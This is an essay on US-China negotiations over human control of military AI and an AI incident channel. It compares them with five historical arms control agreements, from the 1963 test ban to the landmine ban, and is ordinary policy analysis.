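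The September visit produced the firmest results. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, traces the incident channel to a meeting shortly beforehand between Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices. American officials proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. China emphasized human control that month and included it in its readout, but Xinhua left it off the list of eight things the two presidents had agreed. The headline of the Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) described the visit as Xi urging safeguards while Trump resisted curbs.

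By November the positions looked almost reversed. In a television interview the day after the meeting, Bessent, an American official, announced a joint rule about human involvement in warfare. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) contained only a general sentence about AI and did not mention military decisions. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) found no mention of the agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Trump had spoken of "minimum guardrails", and he and Xi had talked about superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

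Xi may well have agreed to the rule, which would fit Chinese policy. In March, a defence ministry spokesman had insisted that people must keep control of "all relevant weapon systems", according to Xinhua's *'Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications'* (2026). But Chinese officers are unlikely to change their procedures because of something an American said on television.

Neither government had given details by early December, when Catherine Thorbecke noted again in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump had provided none. The two sides had also promised a further exchange under the AI dialogue in November, but Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting doesn't mention it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

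### Which decisions, which weapons, and what a person must do

In an interview quoted by AsiaOne, Bessent gave three versions of the rule. The first was that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. The second was that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The third was that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. Suppose a naval drone patrolling a strait picks out a small boat and sinks it, with no human involved in the decision. The first version forbids this. The second probably allows it, because sinking one small boat is hardly a major action. The third also allows it if an admiral launched the patrol a week earlier.

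It is just as unclear which weapons the rule covers. Many warships carry guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would be too slow. Navies used such guns long before the current debate about superintelligence, and no navy would give them up. China's wording avoids the difficulty with the word "relevant", which lets officials decide later which weapons the rule covers. The same word appears in the Chinese position at the February 2026 military AI summit, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

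People usually call the missing standard meaningful human control, but they dispute how far it requires someone to understand and decide what a weapon does. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons avoids the phrase and calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which can vary from weapon to weapon. In 2022 China told UN talks that the features of an unacceptable autonomous weapon include having no human control throughout its operation and being impossible to stop once started. Most weapons that an army would want to buy have an off switch, so they would not count as unacceptable under these criteria.

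### Proposals from Sisson and Jiang

About two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington, two members of the track-two dialogue, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, tried to narrow the rule. They set out an American and a Chinese view in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*.

Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications, or on its strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under a hacker's control, and the country under attack could have only minutes to work out whether its rival had ordered it. Jiang would draw explicit red lines against AI deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. He would also protect energy, finance and healthcare.

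These proposals are much more specific than "human control" because they name the targets and the forbidden act. They would still allow a general to order a cyberattack on the other side's nuclear command, since both authors worry about attacks nobody intended and did not try to ban intended ones. The meaning of "start" could also be disputed. If an officer launches an AI agent in January with orders to look for weaknesses in a power grid, and in June it finds one and exploits it, a lawyer could argue that a human started the attack.

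Jiang also asked for a shared definition of meaningful human control, so that the two countries can't use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. For example, both navies might promise that an officer will approve every attack. In one navy, the officer might see a picture of the target and the source of the intelligence, and the system would wait for his approval. In the other, he might see a list of coordinates, and the system would go ahead after ten seconds unless he objected. Both navies could truthfully report that a human was in control. A useful definition would have to specify what the officer sees, how long he has to decide, and whether his silence counts as approval.

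Jiang, in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, calls for more research on how armed forces actually use AI, which is needed before anyone can define meaningful human control in practice. Armed forces are reluctant to share that information with a rival. By mid-September 2026, neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals.

### The strikes on Iran as a hard case

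The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, over-reliance on AI and a failure to heed warnings. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so how much AI contributed remains uncertain.

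Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The system reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026) reports that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike on the school.

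If Amodei is right, the strikes would have complied with every version of Bessent's rule, because people decided to go to war and approved the targets. But 1,000 targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. One officer approving them all could have done little more than click, while fifty officers sharing the work would have had more than an hour for each target. Bessent's wording doesn't distinguish between these cases, although most people would say only the second involves much control.

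Even people with time to think may defer to the machine, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) argues that neither country can assume its own officers are immune, especially under stress, and that the two governments could therefore cooperate on the problem. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, calls a related problem cognitive offloading, which means leaving one's thinking to a tool, as when a driver follows the satnav and can't say afterwards which way he went.

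Whether the Iran strikes respected human control also depends on why someone wants the rule. Those who want to prevent accidental wars can be satisfied, because no machine started this one, but those who think a person must answer for each death will ask what the officer knew about the building in Minab. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, has cited AI-directed strikes in this war as evidence that AI now plays a key role on the battlefield. His description and Amodei's, in which a human makes the final decision, could both be accurate.

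A more specific rule could bring these people closer to agreement. It might require the approving officer to see when the intelligence was gathered and to confirm that someone had checked the site for schools and hospitals. Governments worried about civilian deaths could support that, as could those worried about escalation, since bombing a school can widen a war. If old intelligence did lead to the Minab strike, seeing its date might have helped, though it would not have made anyone listen to a warning.

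### Whether anyone would answer the hotline

The purpose of the incident channel is still unclear. The two governments haven't defined "incident" or explained what each would tell the other, as Berkowitz pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Bessent's original idea was about openness between the two leading AI powers, while Jiang wants a dedicated military hotline for emergencies. One country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, the other country might take the response for an attack, and both could retaliate before anyone understood what had happened. A quick message that the operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation might stop this.

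Such a message only helps if one side is willing to send it and the other answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Chinese officials refused to take calls from their American counterparts. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, thinks this happens because junior officers in the Chinese system can't speak for themselves, and nobody wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have settled on a response. She says that "may take days if not longer", while Jiang's scenario allows only minutes.

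In the balloon affair, China may simply have chosen not to talk. Its defence ministry said at the time that it had declined the call because the United States had not created the proper atmosphere for dialogue. Better procedures would not have prevented a deliberate snub. The delay Freeman describes might be easier to fix. Leaders could authorise a duty officer in advance to send a few fixed messages, such as "we have seen this and did not order it", without consulting anyone. The officer would need to be sure the message was true, which is hard if the operation is secret even from him.

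In September the two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) treated this as separate from the AI channel. In an emergency it could be hard to know which line to use, because an AI failure might first appear as a military incident.

### What the talks are for

Americans who favour talking to China about AI disagree about what the talks should achieve. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would probably put some limits on China's AI development and modest limits on American capabilities. The industry analyst Paul Triolo doesn't expect arms control, but thinks the governments could set up a way to manage crises, with red lines around cyber operations, autonomous military escalation and the theft of models. MacCarthy and Schonander,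 who report both views, think even Triolo hopes for too much. They want technical experts to compare how they test models and reduce risks, without trading concessions.

Lonergan puts the September agreements in another category, confidence-building measures. These are voluntary steps that help rivals see what each other is doing and lower the risk of an accidental war. She says the dialogue and the channel have no enforcement or verification and would not restrain AI development in either country. Her description of what the governments have signed so far seems accurate.

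The purpose of the talks affects when the two sides could agree on human control. MacCarthy and Schonander don't want the talks to aim even for shared norms, and they would leave red lines until the two sides had rebuilt some trust. Jiang's common definition is a shared norm, so under their plan it would have to wait. Some Chinese experts seem more impatient. Xiao, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, recommends that the two countries define security red lines and recognise each other's. Sun thinks the Lima statement already drew a clear one, but it rules out little beyond a machine making the final decision to launch, so it would affect few decisions.

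Those who want a wider agreement have mostly given up on a global one for now. The South China Morning Post reports that the head of the UN's disarmament research institute considers a convention on military AI unrealistic, although countries broadly accept that humans must keep control over the use of force. He wants the United States and China to discuss a moratorium on crossing technical thresholds that scientists would define. Such a moratorium would be a binding limit of the kind McGuire wants, and it would be much harder to agree on than a telephone line.

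The choice of negotiators may decide the question before talks begin. In China, the foreign ministry's arms control department handles AI alongside nuclear weapons and missiles. The United States has no equivalent office, and its Treasury secretary has led on AI. The first AI dialogue under Trump took place as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade officials can set up a channel and arrange a meeting, but they can't say what an officer must check before approving a strike. Mismatched delegations spoiled the Geneva talks, and the same problem could easily recur with the roles changed.

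### Whether the rule has constrained anyone

Neither government has publicly cancelled, delayed or redesigned a weapon because of what the two presidents agreed. The nuclear promise required almost no change from either side. The United States had already made it, and there is no sign that Chinese leaders wanted to let software start a nuclear war. The Shenzhen rule also seems to require little change, at least in the version about launching major operations, because presidents and party leaders like to decide for themselves when to go to war. Bessent implied this when he insisted that the rule had nothing to do with competition.

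Human control has been more contentious where accepting it might mean giving something up. Early in 2026 Anthropic insisted on keeping its models out of fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the American government then told agencies to phase out the company's products, according to Fudan Development Institute's *Anthropic and the Risks of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*. Officials may have objected only to a supplier setting the limits, so this doesn't prove that the Pentagon wanted such weapons. When the Chinese defence ministry called for human primacy in March, it was answering a question about the same kind of American pressure on technology companies, so the call was partly a chance to criticise a rival. In February, both governments had declined to sign a declaration that would have applied human responsibility to weapons in general.

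Even if nobody wants automatic retaliation now, a promise not to use it can be useful later. Suppose one country deploys missiles that could destroy the other's leadership within five minutes. Automatic retaliation would start to look attractive to the threatened country, but the Lima statement would forbid it, and officers who opposed the idea could point to their own president's words. Nobody knows whether that would be enough to prevent it, since neither country can check the other's launch software and a government could automate retaliation in secret.

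Sisson's rule on cyberattacks would be a better test, because accepting it would mean giving up an advantage that a government might want. Speed matters a great deal in cyber operations, and both militaries have reasons to let AI act without waiting for a person.

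## Arms control agreements whose parties had different aims

The oldest US-Chinese understanding on military AI is barely two years old, so nobody knows how it would fare in a serious crisis. Older arms control agreements have been through wars, new technologies and changes of government. Examples with very different histories include the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests, the US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, the ban on biological weapons, the treaty limiting missile defences, and the ban on landmines. In all five cases, governments agreed to the same rule but wanted somewhat different things from it.

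### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

In March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini atoll in the Pacific. It was almost twice as powerful as expected, and fallout sickened islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, according to the State Department's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*. Public fear of fallout kept a test ban on the agenda for years, but the leaders who signed one had other reasons too. President John F. Kennedy worried that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and hoped to slow China's progress toward them. The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, was quarrelling with China and wanted calmer relations with the United States after the Cuban missile crisis.

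For years the negotiators tied the test ban to larger questions of disarmament and, as Sunstein might have predicted, could not agree on either. Until January 1959 the United States and Britain would not give up testing without progress on other kinds of arms control, and in June 1961 Khrushchev insisted that a ban had to come with general and complete disarmament. France kept making a similar demand and never signed.

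Inspection was a harder problem. In 1956 Soviet Premier Nikolai Bulganin argued that nobody could test a bomb in secret, so a ban needed no inspectors. President Dwight Eisenhower doubted this, given the size of the Soviet Union. Experts from both sides met in Geneva in 1958 and designed a network of 170 to 180 monitoring posts on land and ten at sea. New data from American tests then showed that underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. They eventually lowered their demand to a minimum of seven visits a year, but the Soviet Union wouldn't accept more than three. The two sides also disagreed about who could be on the teams and how large an area they could search. Soviet leaders regarded the visits as a form of espionage, according to *The Limited Test Ban Treaty*.

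According to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United States and Britain proposed two alternative nuclear test bans in August 1962: one on all tests, with inspections, and one that exempted underground tests and required no inspections. The Soviet Union rejected the second, then took up the same idea the following July. After eight years of argument, negotiators finished the treaty in ten days once they had dropped the ban on underground tests, which neither side could verify from a distance.

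The negotiators also planned for peaceful nuclear explosions. American and Soviet engineers hoped to use them to dig canals and reservoirs, but they are difficult to distinguish from weapons tests. The treaty therefore bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion, or any other nuclear explosion" in the atmosphere, in space or under water. It allows underground explosions unless they spread radioactive debris beyond the country's borders. In January 1965 Soviet engineers blasted out a reservoir at Chagan, in what is now Kazakhstan, and some debris drifted over Japan. Taken literally, this broke the treaty. The United States asked for an explanation but didn't let the matter endanger the agreement, and debris from some of its own cratering explosions later crossed the border too. A government could tolerate small leaks whether it was worried about fallout or about the spread of the bomb.

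A later dispute did divide the parties by their reasons for supporting the treaty. The preamble commits them to seek an end to all nuclear tests, and in 1988 Mexico and five other countries proposed an amendment that would have turned the treaty into a complete ban. They gathered enough support to force a conference, which met in January 1991. But an amendment needs the consent of all three original parties, and the United States made clear that it would block any such change. Mexico and its allies had taken the preamble as a promise, while the United States wanted the limited ban for its own sake and still wanted to test weapons underground.

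The treaty served some of the aims behind it well and others badly. It reduced fallout, although France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks it did little to limit the superpowers' arms race but slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive. The United States and the Soviet Union carried out most of their tests after 1963. Today 125 countries belong to the treaty, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. It has lasted partly because it left its main parties free to do what they most wanted.

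Moving the tests underground may also have weakened the campaign for a complete ban, because people had less reason to worry about fallout in their children's milk. A narrow AI agreement that removed the most visible danger could weaken support for a broader one in the same way.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

American and Soviet ships harassed each other throughout the 1960s, cutting across each other's bows and pointing guns. In May 1967, an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. The United States proposed talks in 1968 and the Soviet Union accepted in 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972 after only two rounds of talks.

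Both navies wanted to avoid accidents, so their reasons for agreeing overlapped more than those of the governments in the test ban talks. The U.S. Navy (2018) still describes the agreement as based on a mutual interest in safe navigation and flight. But the Americans also wanted to operate near Soviet forces without interference, and the Soviet navy valued being recognized as an equal.

The rules govern how ships behave, not how many each side has. Captains may not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, or shine searchlights at their bridges. According to FAS, they should normally give three to five days' notice of activities that might endanger ships or aircraft. Other rules are looser. Ships must stay "well clear" to avoid the risk of collision, but the text gives no distance. Soviet negotiators wanted a fixed distance and the Americans didn't, so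 the two sides left the question to a committee, which never set one.

A phrase as loose as "well clear" would be a weakness in the Shenzhen understanding. It caused less trouble at sea because naval officers already shared an idea of safe seamanship, much as judges share a body of precedent. They could also argue about what it meant, since each side sends complaints through its naval attachés and the two navies meet every year to review them. Nobody has to inspect a base, because the crew affected by a violation sees it and can photograph it. The first review led to a 1973 protocol that extended the ban on simulated attacks to cover nonmilitary ships.

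The reviews were tested in 1980, a few months after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, describes how Soviet ships and aircraft harassed the USS *Harlan County* as it watched an exercise in the Barents Sea. The Americans counted eight violations in April, and the head of the US Navy considered postponing the review due in Moscow on 12 May. A Pentagon lawyer, M. J. Cifrino, objected that the Soviet Union might then claim the United States had breached the agreement, and that the review was the right place to complain. The delegation went but declined the more lavish entertainment, and its Soviet hosts repeatedly pointed out that their navy hadn't invaded Afghanistan.

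In 1983 John Lehman, President Ronald Reagan's navy secretary, said of the agreement, "It's worked very well." He said that Soviet crews stopped certain kinds of harassment after the Americans raised them at a review, and that American pilots changed how they approached Soviet bombers. Lehman was not enthusiastic about good relations with Moscow, so his praise carries some weight. His account is also rare evidence that an agreement led governments to change what their forces did.

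The agreement was less useful where the two governments wanted different things. In February 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea. The Americans believed they had a right to pass through Soviet territorial waters, and the Soviet navy wanted to keep them out. The agreement covered only the high seas, so it didn't settle the question. In 1989 the governments had to write a separate joint statement on the right of passage.

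The agreement also hasn't prevented deliberate shows of force. In April 2016, two Russian attack aircraft flew low and close to the USS *Donald Cook* in the Baltic, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. But the annual talks continued after the end of the Soviet Union and Russia's seizure of Crimea, and the two navies met again in Moscow in 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists twelve NATO countries that had signed similar agreements with the Soviet Union.

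The United States and China made a similar-looking agreement in January 1998 to consult regularly about safety at sea, but it set no detailed rules of conduct. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot. The consultations had not resolved the underlying dispute over whether such flights were lawful. China cancelled a round of consultations in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The agreement is a worrying precedent for the new AI incident channel, which also began without agreed rules.

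### The Biological Weapons Convention

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. His officials had concluded that the weapons were unpredictable, slow and of little use to a country with nuclear weapons. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying that the United States would respond to a germ attack with nuclear weapons. Some scientists had also argued that because germs are cheap, showing the world how to make good weapons from them would help poorer countries threaten the United States.

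Britain had already proposed a treaty that dealt with biological weapons separately from chemical ones. The Soviet Union opposed the separation until 1971, and the convention opened for signature in April 1972. The parties promised never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins in types or quantities that "have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". They created no inspectorate. A country that suspected another of a violation could ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

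Within about two years of signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that hid a new weapons programme. The whole Soviet effort eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but couldn't prove it. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. The programme continued into the early 1990s, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted the deception and ordered an end to the work.

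Dozens of governments joined the convention for different reasons and, as far as anyone knows, kept their promise, so differing reasons don't seem to explain why it failed. The Soviet leadership had reasons for signing, such as diplomatic credit, but seems to have had no reason for wanting the rule itself, at least as it applied to Soviet laboratories. That isn't an incompletely theorized agreement, because the parties to one accept the rule.

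Moscow therefore acted in bad faith, but that doesn't explain why it cheated so much more on biological weapons than on nuclear tests. One reason is that cheating was much easier to hide. Other countries can detect traces of an explosion in the atmosphere, but a plant that grows anthrax can look like one that makes vaccines. Soviet officials may also have believed that the United States was secretly continuing its own programme, and some historians think American disinformation encouraged that belief. If so, both countries were worse off because neither could check what the other was doing.

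Inspectors might not have found the Soviet Union's hidden programme quickly. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors had far greater powers in Iraq than any treaty is likely to allow, yet the Iraqi government didn't admit to making biological weapons until 1995. But inspections would have made the Soviet programme riskier and more expensive. The failure is best explained by the Soviet government wanting to cheat and the treaty letting it do so at little risk or expense.

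The difference in reasons also did some indirect damage. A government that thinks a weapon is nearly useless has little reason to insist on inspections, because it doesn't much mind if its rival keeps some. Washington had already renounced the weapons on its own, so its restraint didn't depend on Moscow's compliance. Similarly, a government that thought AI escaping human control was science fiction might sign a ban on self-copying systems without asking for a way to check compliance.

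Honest governments have also found the convention's wording hard to interpret. In the late 1990s the CIA had a copy of a Soviet biological bomblet built and tested, without live germs, to learn how well it would spread them. Some American officials thought this was defensive research, while others thought the convention forbade it, since it bans weapons designed to deliver germs and makes no explicit exception for studying them. The convention had no standing body that could settle the question. Governments spent years negotiating a protocol with inspections, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would expose secrets without catching cheats. The same trade-off between inspection and secrecy had held up the test ban.

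### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty in May 1972. It forbade each country to defend its whole territory against ballistic missiles, but allowed each two sites for shooting them down, which they cut to one each in 1974. The usual reason given for these limits is that defences encourage attackers to build more missiles to get through them. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, made that argument to Congress a few weeks after the signing.

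The political scientist Emanuel Adler traced this reasoning to a small group of American scientists and strategists. In his account, they worked out around 1960 why two nuclear powers might both be safer if neither could protect itself from retaliation. Officials in Washington gradually took up the theory. Soviet scientists heard it at unofficial meetings, and the American government eventually based its negotiations on it. Stix and Maas use the episode as a precedent for AI researchers, because the scientists agreed on concrete policy goals and stayed in contact with officials and Soviet colleagues.

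If Adler is right, the two sides agreed about the reasons for the treaty much more than it appears, since they had come to share an unusual and rather technical idea about what keeps the peace. Soviet statements from the time offer some support for this. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, told President Lyndon Johnson and his defence secretary that it made no sense to object to defensive weapons. By the end of 1969, the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, was expressing worry that missile defences were destabilizing.

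But the declassified documents in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) suggest that the people in charge never fully accepted the theory. In May 1969 Kissinger told Nixon that a ban on missile defences was probably not in America's interest, because it would make a Soviet counterattack more destructive and might weaken a president's nerve in a crisis. He later admitted in private that he had "no military rationale" for the missile sites he was demanding. He wanted them because the administration had already asked Congress for the money and because they put pressure on Moscow. Soviet leaders may also have had a practical reason for agreeing to limits. The CIA reported in 1970 that they had scaled back the defences around Moscow, probably because they realised that a determined attack would overwhelm those defences.

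*The Purposes of Arms Control* finds the same mixture of aims at lower levels of the American government. The State Department and the arms control agency wanted to block a weapon they considered dangerous whoever had it. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, and his deputy, David Packard, thought American technology would eventually produce the better system. They accepted strict limits only because Congress wouldn't pay for a large system soon and they didn't want the Soviet Union to build one in the meantime. They also wanted to keep a testing programme, even though a complete ban would have been easier to verify. Their side insisted on a clause that let either country leave if its "supreme interests" were threatened, which Soviet negotiators thought unnecessary.

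So Adler seems right about the scientists and many of the diplomats, but the treaty also needed the support of officials who saw it as a temporary bargain. The two groups could agree because the scientists and diplomats got their limits immediately, while the officials hoped to be free of them later.

Verification of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty mostly worked. Each side monitored the other with its own satellites and other means, promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring, and could raise complaints in the Standing Consultative Commission. In the 1980s American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia, although the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country, facing outwards. In the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313*, Reagan told the American delegation to a treaty review to press for the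 radar's removal. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and took the radar down.

The ABM Treaty did not make clear whether its bans covered lasers. Article V bans developing, testing or deploying missile defences at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers, but the treaty defines a missile defence system as "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. The parties added a statement, reprinted in the Christian Science Monitor's *ABM Treaty excerpts*, that if anyone created systems based on "other physical principles", limits on them "would be subject to discussion".

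Under the narrow reading, which the American government had followed since 1972, "currently" merely described the technology of the day. Article V therefore covered lasers in space too, and the added statement was about lasers at fixed sites on land. Supporters of the broad reading argued that the statement would have been pointless if the treaty already covered new technologies, so each side could develop and test space lasers but would have to discuss limits before deploying them.

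American officials had foreseen this. In July 1971 one negotiator cabled home that laser weapons sounded like "Buck Rogers", the science fiction hero, but that Pentagon representatives thought it unwise to block new technology. Gerard Smith, the head of the delegation, wanted to cover every conceivable system. Kissinger preferred to put the question off because he didn't expect it to matter until the 1980s. Nixon sided with Smith on mobile systems, including those in space, but wanted to keep research on land-based lasers. He also told the delegation not to discuss future systems in detail, to avoid drawing attention to American interest in them. A frank discussion might have revealed that interest, but it would also have left a clearer record of what both sides meant.

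The question arose again almost exactly when Kissinger had expected. In 1983 Reagan started the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme of research on missile defence, much of it in space. McFarlane (1985), in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, told Reagan that a new interpretation of the ABM Treaty had emerged while officials were exploring the limits on this research. The White House's *The ABM Treaty and the SDI Program* (1985), a directive Reagan signed on 11 October, called the broader reading "fully justified" but kept the programme within the narrow one for the time being. It claimed that the American view of the limits on new technology had reflected "more our hopes" than anything the Soviet Union had agreed to.

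Officials later called the broad reading the "Legally Correct Interpretation", according to a paper published by the State Department. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* also made a practical case for it, arguing that the narrow reading was stopping scientists from building on their early breakthroughs. Several people who had negotiated the treaty rejected the broad reading, the Soviet government insisted on the narrow one, and Congress refused to pay for tests that went beyond it. The Clinton administration formally restored the narrow reading in 1993.

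The legal dispute over one word reflected a disagreement about the treaty's purpose. In the same directive, Reagan described a future in which nations no longer relied on the threat of retaliation, and called the goal "moral and noble". He was rejecting the theory that the scientists Adler describes had spread. Someone who thinks the treaty exists to keep both countries vulnerable will naturally read it as covering lasers in space, while someone who hopes to end that vulnerability will look for room to test them. Cameron recounts that in the same year the strategist Thomas Schelling, who had helped develop the theory, complained that arms control had "gone off the tracks" since the early 1970s.

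Rather than reinterpret the treaty, President George W. Bush's administration accepted that its plans were incompatible with it, and argued that the danger now came from countries such as Iraq and North Korea. Bush gave notice in December 2001, and the United States left in June 2002. People who had seen missile defence as inherently dangerous thought this betrayed the treaty's purpose, but those who had supported the treaty to buy time no longer had a reason to keep it. *The Purposes of Arms Control* treats the range of purposes as the treaty's great strength, because it let supporters of disarmament join the coalition in the 1980s. But the treaty lost an essential supporter when that supporter's reason for backing it expired, as the earlier model of separate reasons would predict.

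### The landmine ban

Governments adopted the Mine Ban Convention in 1997 after a campaign by charities, mine victims and sympathetic countries such as Canada and Norway. Mines were killing and maiming thousands of civilians a year, often long after the wars had ended. Most members shared this humanitarian concern to some degree. Countries with many mines also wanted help clearing them, and some armies had decided they could manage without the weapon. More than 160 states joined, but the United States, China and Russia stayed out.

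The members promised "never under any circumstances" to use, make, keep or transfer anti-personnel mines. They had to destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten, but could ask for more time to clear it. Compliance depends mainly on members' annual reports about themselves, though campaigners also watch for use of the mines. Other members can ask for a fact-finding mission, but they have preferred quieter discussions.

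The main hard case is mines meant for vehicles. The convention doesn't ban a mine that only a vehicle should set off, even if it has a device that explodes when somebody tampers with it. But some of these mines are so sensitive that a person can set one off by walking into a tripwire. Members that put protecting civilians first have argued that the ban covers such mines because of what they do, while others go by what the designer intended. They have never settled the argument, and most have carried on regardless.

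Finland and Poland joined the mine ban convention only in 2012. Finland had long regarded mines as a cheap way to defend its border with Russia, but it destroyed about a million of them after joining. In 2022 Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine and used mines there on a vast scale. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania recommended leaving the convention to give their forces more freedom in choosing weapons. The three Baltic states left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February.

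Security had come to matter more to these governments because the threat had grown, though they didn't say they had stopped caring about civilians. The main threat came from Russia, which had never accepted the ban, so their own restraint had never led Russia to show any. Although the members shared a reason for the ban, some left when another reason outweighed it. Norway also borders Russia but stayed, so geography doesn't fully explain who left. Most other members are much further from Russia and gave up little by staying.

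The withdrawals were at least open, since the convention requires six months' notice and other governments could see who was leaving and why. A country that is at war when the six months run out can't leave until the war ends. Ukraine was already at war, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending its obligations instead. Several members objected that the convention doesn't allow this. The rule was designed to keep countries from leaving when they most want the weapon, but Ukraine's survival was at stake, and the other members had no practical way to enforce the rule.

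### Comparing the five agreements

| Agreement | Main reasons for joining | Checks on compliance | Hard case | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Fallout; the spread of nuclear weapons; calmer relations | Each country's own instruments | Debris from underground explosions that crossed borders | Lasted, but testing moved underground |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Safety; American freedom to operate; Soviet status | Crews' own observations and annual reviews | Passage through territorial waters | Reviews survived several crises |
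| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | United States: little military use and fear of cheap imitators; Soviet Union: probably diplomatic credit | No inspections | Research with both defensive and offensive uses | Secret Soviet violation on a huge scale |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Stability; saving money; time to develop better defences | Satellites and a standing commission | Lasers and other new technologies | Dispute in 1985, American exit in 2002 |
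| Mine Ban Convention, 1997 | Protection of civilians; help with clearance; low military value to some armies | Members' own reports and outside campaigners | Sensitive anti-vehicle mines | Five European states left in 2025 and 2026 |

Neither verification nor shared reasons alone can explain which agreements in the table lasted. The ABM Treaty had good verification and still ended. The landmine ban probably rested on a more widely shared purpose than the test ban did, yet it lost members and the test ban did not.

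By 2001, missile defence technology had improved, Russia was much weaker than the Soviet Union had been, and American leaders were more worried about smaller countries. Any one of these changes might have been enough to end the ABM Treaty. The features of each agreement were also linked. The test ban was easy to verify because its negotiators had left out the tests that were hard to verify, which were also the tests both countries most wanted to continue. We can't tell from this treaty alone how much of its success came from verification and how much from restricting so little.

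This section covers these five cases because their outcomes differed, not because they are typical. They can show what is possible, for instance that rivals can keep a rule while wanting different things from it, but not how often it happens. Nor can they be used to separate the effect of the parties' reasons from the effects of verification and power. That would require many agreements with similar checks and similar balances of power but different mixtures of reasons, and too few such agreements exist.

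### One rule for different reasons, or an exchange of promises

The parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 had different aims, but they accepted different obligations, each partly in exchange for another, rather than one rule for different reasons. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, the five recognised nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament in good faith, and all parties were to share in the peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

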